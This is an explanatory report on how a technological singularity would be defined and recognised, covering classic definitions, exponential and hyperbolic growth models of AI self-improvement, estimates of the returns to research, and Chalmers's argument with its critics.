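# How a technological singularity would be recognised, and how it could be mistaken

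## What is meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions of the idea, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI), particularly AI that builds better AI. For decades, the people who wrote about it, many of them mathematicians or novelists, placed it in the future. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceXAI, claimed that it had arrived, but there was no agreed test for checking the claim.

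Some of that difficulty comes from missing evidence, but a good deal comes from the word "singularity", which writers have used for events with different causes and durations. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI in 2026 and still disagree about whether a singularity has begun.

### The original definitions

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have used the word "singularity" in this way, but his remark survives only at second hand. In a memorial essay, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that this progress gives the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He gave the idea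 a single sentence, which included no date or mechanism and didn't mention thinking machines.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The mathematician and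 novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted Good's definition at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

Vinge expected technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he named four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Such entities would greatly speed up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent entities. He called this a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

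Vinge also listed signs that should precede a singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite was truly productive. Ideas would also spread faster. He estimated that a radical idea had once taken decades to enter the general culture and now took about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Science-fiction writers already found that their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable, and he expected other creative people to have the same difficulty. The triggering event would probably surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

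He also described the opposite case, in which brains turned out to have far more computing power than most researchers believed, or machines could not think at all. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the complex design work. The period that followed would look like a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress".

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the passage where he introduces it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life, from business models to death. Unlike Vinge, who describes a point, Kurzweil describes a period, and this passage does not mention superhuman intelligence.

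### How the definitions differ

In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), written for the Sapience Project, a think tank in London, Amnon Eden identifies three components that careful accounts of a mid-century singularity share. *Acceleration* is the speeding-up of some quantity, which different authors take to be intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output or the density of energy flows. *Discontinuity* is a turning point in history after which earlier ways of understanding the world fail. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which nothing reaches an outside observer, and notes that accounts differ on how long the turning point lasts, from a few hours to several decades. *Superintelligence* means minds so far beyond human ones that measures such as IQ stop being informative.

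Eden holds that all careful accounts contain acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, though the original texts fit this description unevenly. Von Neumann's remark includes the first two but not superintelligence. Vinge noticed this and thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a "glut of technical riches". Kurzweil's passage mainly emphasises pace. It is also possible to accept some of the components and reject others. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and the arrival of superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank this step above earlier jumps in complexity. Showing that AI progress is speeding up therefore establishes only one of the three components.

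Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted advocates of the singularity into schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil, John Smart). Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong form, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and forecasters can date the arrival of new technologies with fair precision.
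- **Event Horizon** (Vinge). Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong form, nobody can predict a mind without being at least as smart as it is, just as nobody can foresee the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing at its level. The future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter. In the strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a chain of nuclear fissions that has gone critical.

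The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long-observed regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The Event Horizon school denies that anyone can make such a forecast, and the Intelligence Explosion school expects progress to run much faster than the old curve. If AI capability keeps to a smooth, well-predicted curve, that favours Kurzweil's version and counts somewhat against the strong form of Vinge's.

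Yudkowsky's three groups do not cover every meaning of the term. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature, though he agreed that these three groups were the main ones. For Theodore Modis, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow, which is nearly the reverse of what most people mean. On that reading, the singularity may already have happened. D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and put its centre at 1925. Other writers mean a shift to a new form of organisation. By that definition, the economist Robin Hanson's account of long-run growth, with its jumps from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, implies several past singularities. Sandberg adds that a singularity might be confined to one small group or spread across the whole economy, and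 might run on the timescale of computers or of history.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a quantity ceases to have a finite value. An exponential curve has none. If a quantity doubles every *d* years, its size after *t* years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

which is finite at every date, and each doubling takes exactly as long as the one before. An observer at any place on the curve sees a flat past and a steep future. The apparent bend in a graph of it moves when someone changes the scale of the axis.

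A hyperbola is different. Its formula is

x(t) = C / (T − t)

where *C* is a constant and *T* a fixed date. The quantity doubles each time half of the remaining interval passes. With 80 years to go, the next doubling takes 40 years, the one after it 20, then 10, then 5, and infinitely many doublings fit in before *T*. Here there really is a special date.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a critic of the idea, described the singularity in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) as exponential growth worked through to its logical conclusion. Taken literally, that conclusion is just more exponential growth, which is finite at every date and so has no special one. The same is true of Kurzweil's own model. In Sandberg's reconstruction, it is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows, but it also stays finite at every date. Any year that Kurzweil names for the singularity must therefore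 come from a threshold he has chosen on the curve.

Hardly anyone believes that a real quantity will become infinite. Some critics have dismissed the subject because they think it requires this, but Sandberg thinks they are mistaken. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take to mark the limits of those theories. An infinity in a growth model would likewise mark the point where something the model omits becomes dominant. World population, for example, closely followed a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date, but it has departed from that curve since 1970.

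Which curve self-improving AI would follow depends on how much each gain in capability adds to the speed of the next. To tell an exponential from a hyperbola, an observer has to track the doubling time over a period. A single fall in the doubling time fits a hyperbola and a one-off shift to a faster exponential equally well, so only repeated falls favour the hyperbola.

### What an observer could check

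Each of the four definitions implies a criterion, though none of the four men wrote his down as a test.

| Definition | What has to happen | Is it observable? | Does it depend on the observer? | Can anyone check it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Human affairs cease to continue in their familiar form | Yes, loosely | Yes, on which affairs count as familiar | No, only in retrospect |
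| Good | A machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and machines design better machines | Yes, with access to the machines and the design work | Little | In part, chiefly by the developer |
| Vinge | Existing models of the world stop working | Only through failed predictions | Heavily | Only against forecasts written down beforehand |
| Kurzweil | Change becomes so fast that it transforms life irreversibly | The pace is, once someone picks a quantity | Yes, since "so rapid" has no threshold | The pace, yes; irreversibility, no |

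Good's criterion is the best of these because whether machines or people designed a given system, and whether that system went on to design a better one, are facts that don't depend on who is asking. The phrase "all the intellectual activities" makes the criterion hard to apply. A single activity at which a person still does better would refute the claim that a machine surpasses people in all of them, and no finite set of tests could fully confirm it. Another difficulty is that the facts about design are held inside companies.

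Vinge's criterion is the weakest as a test, because forecasts often fail for ordinary reasons and one forecaster may predict what another cannot. Vinge's notes for a conference talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), describe the reasoning of people who hope to amplify their own intelligence. They think that if they grow smarter along with the technology, the singularity might seem as navigable to them as past technological revolutions did. The same event would then be a singularity only for people who had not amplified their intelligence.

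Vinge's symptoms are much easier to observe, but they do little to distinguish a singularity from an ordinary technological boom, which would also automate skilled work and speed the spread of ideas. Whether hardware progress levelled off was a better test, because a levelling-off would have counted against his prediction. Vinge judged in 2010 that hardware was still on track. This weakened one reason for expecting no singularity, but fell far short of showing that one had started. Historical statistics are similarly limited. They can bear on claims about long-run acceleration, but Sandberg doubts that they can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to develop from a process already under way.

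In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) tried to measure progress towards the singularity objectively. They took nine abilities, including learning, creativity, reasoning and proactivity, and seven AI milestones from 1996 to 2017, including Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov and the poker program Libratus's win against four professionals. They gave each ability a starting probability of 50%, then used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to raise it as the milestones were reached. The mean final probability across the nine abilities was 83%.

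The rule is sound, but Lara and colleagues supplied the probabilities that went into it. The averaging is also hard to defend, because two of the nine abilities received no evidence and stayed at 50%, and a general intelligence would presumably need all nine. Multiplying the nine final figures, on the crude assumption that they are independent, gives about 14%. Lara and colleagues equate the singularity with an artificial general intelligence that surpasses people, and their 83% is the probability that one will come at some time. More importantly for this report, they specify no observation that would show it had come. They do make visibility a condition of the singularity, but they treat it as guaranteed, citing a rhyme in which a secret shared by four is known even to the cat.

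### Four neighbouring terms

That equation with general intelligence is common, and it runs together things that can happen separately.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. It might come before a singularity, but it might not change much if it costs more than the salary of the person it matches. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Vinge distinguished between "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight.

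Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems repeatedly do the work that produces more capable successors. It is "full" when no human work is needed, but it can also cover only some of the work. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves AI software from loops that run through chip design and chip production. It predicts that automation will reach the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, which come from training new models, while chip production has the longest, which come from building new factories. Self-improvement can occur without an intelligence explosion if each round yields less than the one before.

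A technological singularity can mean explosive growth in economic output. Hanson modelled an economy in which machines that can replace workers are at first too expensive to buy. As the machines become cheaper, they displace people, wages fall with the price of computers, and the economy eventually doubles in months instead of years. Sandberg points out that the model does not assume that technological progress speeds up as economic growth does. Growth on that scale would upend most people's lives, even though Good's mechanism would have played no part in it.

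### Two ways of being wrong

A *false alarm* is the conclusion that a singularity has begun when it has not, and a *missed singularity* is a real one that observers take for ordinary progress. Both depend on which definition of singularity is meant. For example, someone who sees output double within a year and announces an intelligence explosion may have raised a false alarm in Good's sense, even if the output figures are right.

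A simple model that Sandberg takes from Yudkowsky shows how the same steady progress can lead people into both errors. Suppose that machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level, and that people are poor at noticing differences below the human range but good at noticing them within it. They will see almost no progress for years, so they are likely to miss what is coming. Then they will see an abrupt leap, and will correctly conclude that machines are overtaking them but mistakenly think that progress has accelerated.

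The choice of criterion also affects which mistake is more likely. Someone who waits for an irreversible transformation of human life will rarely raise a false alarm, but could miss Good's mechanism while it runs inside a laboratory. Someone who judges only by the pace of change will miss less, but will mistake every boom for a singularity. Lara and colleagues assumed that nobody could keep the event secret. Vinge thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off, in which case nobody would be in a position to leak it.

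## When self-improvement would accelerate without limit: the growth models

The capability of self-improving AI would follow a hyperbola, and so go to infinity at a finite date, only if each gain shortened the wait for the next one by enough. Economists can work out how much is enough with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives technological progress in a whole economy. Other researchers have since applied it to AI software.

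### The growth law

Let *A* stand for software quality, meaning how much capability developers get out of a given amount of computing power, or "compute". One way to measure it is to fix a level of performance and see how little compute now reaches it. By this measure, software for training language models improved by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let *R* stand for research effort. The law is then

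growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. It is positive in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady growth there has needed ever more research.

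The ratio r = λ/β is the *returns to research*. If research effort keeps doubling at a regular pace, software quality eventually doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort. At r = 2, doubling the effort quadruples the quality, while at r = 0.5 it raises quality by about 40%.

While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

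growth rate of A = k · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β (that is, r > 1), the growth rate rises as the software improves. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, a factor less than 1. The table shows the results when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings (months) | Time until A becomes infinite |
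|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0 | about 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | about 110 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | never |

At *r* = 2, the doubling times form a geometric series whose total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, however many doublings there are. At *r* = 0.7, progress never stops, but the first five doublings take almost ten years and each later one takes longer than the last. Whether the doubling times shrink depends on *r*, but how quickly they shrink also depends on λ. If *r* = 2 but λ is only 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the limit rises to about 75 months.

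Cases on either side of the threshold look much alike at first. The second doubling takes only about six weeks less at r = 1.2 than at r = 1, but the r = 1.2 curve becomes infinite in the tenth year, while growth at r = 1 always stays finite.

### What the infinity means

The equation must break down before the date when its output becomes infinite, and the worked example shows roughly when. In the r = 2 case, the first 20 doublings make the software about a million times better and take all but about the last 29 hours of the 41 months. The 21st doubling would then take less than nine hours, which is far too short for a large training run.

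*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds this delay into a growth model. It defines a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which compares how strongly a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. The effect of a gain can multiply by at most this number in each cycle, however much research a laboratory does. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect could at most double every six months.

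Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) that the equation also implies an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress almost immediately. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time. Economists fitted the equation to inputs that grew by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise them by orders of magnitude. The equation also treats an improvement in the quality of AI as an increase in its quantity. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve little, and nobody has good data on how many ordinary researchers a cleverer researcher is equivalent to.

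Software efficiency presumably has an upper limit too. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assume that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching effective limits. The low end of that range is about 20 doublings. In the r = 2 example, software would reach even this limit only in the last day or two before the date when the model predicts infinite growth, so nearly all of the upheaval would still happen.

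*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes a system that improves itself forever, with each improvement half the size of the one before. Its intelligence never exceeds twice the starting level. This is more restrictive than r < 1, under which software quality eventually passes any level.

### Weak and strong singularity

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines two kinds of singularity. A *weak singularity* occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. A *strong singularity* occurs when machine intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. Kendiukhov too treats the infinity as an idealisation that marks a change of regime.

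He argues for the strong definition on the grounds that it protects against mistaking something else for a singularity. People disagree about how to measure machine intelligence and what level would count, but a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level anyone might choose, so a strong singularity would also satisfy the weak definition. The weak definition lacks this protection and implies nothing about speed, since AI could overtake people while improving at a constant rate.

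No finite set of observations can confirm a strong singularity, so someone who insisted on the strong definition would avoid false alarms only because they could never raise an alarm at all. At every date before the infinite one, *A* has an ordinary finite value, and curves that never become infinite can pass through the same points. In one of Kendiukhov's examples, the growth rate of AI rises with the logarithm of its intelligence. The result is a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, and it never becomes infinite. Suppose that AI on this curve takes 12 months to go from two units of intelligence to four. The next four doublings take about 7.0, 5.0, 3.9 and 3.2 months. After five doublings it is ahead of the r = 2 hyperbola, which takes almost three months longer to get as far.

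Kendiukhov's basic model also assumes a lot. People improve AI at an exponential rate until it matches them, and after that its growth rate is proportional to its own intelligence. In the terms used above, λ − β = 1, so if λ is no greater than 1, ideas never get harder to find. He uses processor speed as a proxy for intelligence, assumes a brain is 100 times as powerful as the machine, and dates the singularity to about 12 years after 2019. He calls the calculation an illustration and the date a lower bound.

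He then adds random fluctuations to the model. In one set of simulations, the version without fluctuations exploded after 25 periods, while the random versions exploded after about 25 to 200 periods or did not explode within the 200 he simulated. Large fluctuations also made hyperbolic growth look exponential, which would lead observers to miss a singularity. He claims that exponential growth cannot be mistaken for hyperbolic growth, but this seems too strong because a noisy exponential will sometimes produce several short doublings in a row by chance.

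### Compute as a second input

So far research effort has consisted only of researchers, but AI research also needs experiments, and these need chips. Let *L* be research labour, which AI can supply, and *E* the compute available for experiments. A standard way for economists to combine them is

R = L^(1−s) · E^s

where *s* is compute's share of research spending. If AI supplies all the labour and the stock of chips stays fixed, *L* grows with *A* but *E* does not. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ(1−s) − β), and the doublings shorten only if

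r · (1 − s) > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimate that *s* is about two-thirds at leading AI companies, in which case *r* has to exceed 3 for each doubling to be faster than the last. In the *r* = 2 example, each doubling would take 1.12 times as long as the last instead of 0.71 times, and the software level would no longer become infinite after 41 months.

This formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute, though less and less effectively. If the two are worse substitutes than that, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are, and growth slows at any value of *r*. If they are better substitutes, research effort eventually depends almost entirely on labour, and the original condition, r > 1, applies again. The prospects for an intelligence explosion therefore depend as much on how substitutable labour and compute are as on *r*, and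 there is even less evidence about substitutability. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could run experiments that randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

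Compute for training the finished model could be a separate bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. If new algorithms only help at larger scales, better software stops adding capability once there are too few chips to train at those scales. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that companies have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might start looking for methods that suit small runs.

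In practice, the stock of chips grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide AI computing capacity increases by a factor of about 3.3 a year. More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so there is a financial feedback loop as well as a research one. They expect the financial loop to be slower, but it could push the combined feedback over the threshold when the research loop alone falls short.

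### Estimates of r

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in 2025 for Forethought and argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. Davidson and Houlden's later paper models how fast and how large such an explosion could be, but it is not independent confirmation. Davidson and Houlden state that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Epoch AI has also worked on *r*, and in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* it describes the returns to research as crucial to how growth unfolds.

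In the first of two methods, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of *r* were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges were wide enough to include values below 1.

For the second, they used figures on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew by a factor of about 2.3, compute by about 3.7 and software efficiency by roughly 3. With compute weighted at two-thirds, *r* is about 0.96. Allowing for the compute bottleneck divides all their estimates by three, which leaves each below 1.

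Neither measure of effort is good. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique used in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Counting only OpenAI's inputs leaves out the academic work that its researchers use. Ho and Whitfill think that academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise *r*. They also had only an average rate of improvement in output and had to assume that it was constant, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. These errors are too large to distinguish an estimate of 0.96 from one of 1.2, and only the higher value implies that self-improvement would accelerate without limit.

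### The 2026 calculation

Cunningham and colleagues approach the threshold differently, by testing for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement", which writers use in too many ways. Unlike a strong singularity, self-sustaining acceleration can hold at one time and later stop holding.

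Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

- **The return to research.** This is *r*, which they put at 1 because software efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year.
- **How much better software raises capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
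- **How much higher capability raises research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence on this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

For self-improvement to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

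For comparison, they look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI's benefit to engineers was about zero then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

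Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is self-reported and covers only the human part of research, when much of the cost is compute. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only about 4% per point. The calculation also combines staff reports about Claude Mythos Preview with the 16 points for Opus 4.8.

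Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The 9% is an average over a period in which, as Cunningham and colleagues say, the effect was probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues take the tripling from a 2024 study of the initial phase of training, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% average. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

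The calculation is therefore most useful for showing what to measure. In a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper's conclusion that the feedback is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself is reasonable given the values they chose, but it is not robust enough to settle whether an intelligence explosion has begun, especially as the measured speed-up of AI research inside laboratories is disputed.

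### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

The speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether the feedback sustains itself. In Burtsev's model, more money, researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A system whose reproduction number has just passed 1 amplifies its gains so slowly at first that its progress looks ordinary.

He chose the settings of his simulations for illustration. In one, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still brings AGI forward from year 24 to year 21 and superintelligence from year 96 to year 74. In another, the number rises a little above 1, then falls back before AGI arrives because progress has become harder. That brief episode brings AGI forward to about year 13. A self-sustaining acceleration can therefore end without producing a singularity, and its effects can continue afterwards.

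Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a spurt could happen. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress could accelerate for a while but would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster, and least with new designs. In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found savings cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding more.

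An acceleration might also stay inside AI research. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, and AI could gain these rapidly while improving slowly at the work that most of the economy depends on. Good's mechanism would then be operating, at least in a narrow form, but there would be little sign of it in output or wages.

Examining a single laboratory might not reveal self-sustaining acceleration either. Burtsev extends his model to several organisations that learn from one another's published work, tools and former staff. Each organisation can have a reproduction number below 1 while the group's is above 1, because an advance at one speeds up research at another, which later benefits the first. If the real industry works like this, every company could truthfully report that it had not met the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, even though the industry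 had.

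## Whether a singularity is achievable: the main arguments

In the growth models, self-improving AI accelerates without limit only if the returns to research are above a threshold, but estimates of those returns fall on both sides of it. An older debate is about whether there is good reason to expect machines to keep producing better machines at all. Much of it concerns an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010.

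### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast Good's reasoning as a set of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He defined "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

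1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is compatible with a wait of two hundred years. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would be the trivial one that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

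Chalmers gives two reasons to think that people will build AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so a close enough simulation of it should behave as it does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. But he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Two of his main critics do not contest the premise that people will build AI. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence.

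The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation may not be extendible, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He thought machine learning was, because developers could improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Walsh quoted this claim and objected that progress in learning algorithms had been neither rapid nor easy, and that the algorithms often stopped improving however much people adjusted them. Later systems have answered most of this objection. The large gains in software efficiency since 2019 show that machine learning is extendible, but they don't show whether AI can do the extending itself.

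The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. It ends in superintelligence only if the gains do not shrink too quickly along the way. Chalmers therefore relies on a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

### What the proportionality thesis requires

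Let I(x) be the intelligence of a system *x*, and I′(x) the intelligence of the best system that *x* could create. The thesis is that whenever *b* is more intelligent than *a*,

I′(b) / I′(a) ≥ I(b) / I(a)

Suppose that people can build a machine δ times as intelligent as themselves, where δ is greater than 1. The thesis implies that this machine can build another at least δ times as intelligent as itself, so after *n* generations intelligence has risen by a factor of at least δⁿ. With gains of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

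Suppose instead that the thesis fails and each gain is half the one before, as in Walsh's example of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the last machine will be at most about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the process. Both sequences begin with the same 10% step, so the first machine to surpass its designers would be little evidence of how the process would end.

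Chalmers points out that the thesis needs to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, not for every possible mind, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each took six months, 49 generations would take more than 24 years, which would fit his "within decades" but would be slower than the word "explosion" suggests.

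His evidence for the thesis is thin. He remarks that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed could not design anything. These criticisms seem right. They don't show that the thesis is false, but they do mean that the example doesn't support it.

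### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad himself argues that a singularity requires extraordinary growth, and that claiming such growth will happen requires correspondingly strong evidence. He illustrates this with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The burden of proof is lighter for Chalmers, who allows decades for each step, than for Bostrom's model.

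Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He argues that this decline comes from the problem itself rather than the researchers, so handing the work to AI will not stop it.

That is probably true, but progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find. This requires research effort to grow fast enough to make up for the difficulty, which is what the returns to research, *r*, measure. In another of Thorstad's examples, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip went on doubling about every two years. Research effort must therefore have risen about 18-fold, or just over four doublings, during some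 21 doublings of the transistor count. This gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though ideas had become much harder to find. No explosion followed, because chips were not doing the research and the industry also needed people, factories and money.

The need for those other inputs is a better argument against a singularity. Thorstad notes that a single slow step, such as building a chip factory or generating enough energy, could hold up everything else. Critics still make this objection. *RSI Is the New AGI*, for example, quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of an AI company, on the "data and compute bottlenecks" in the way of recursive self-improvement.

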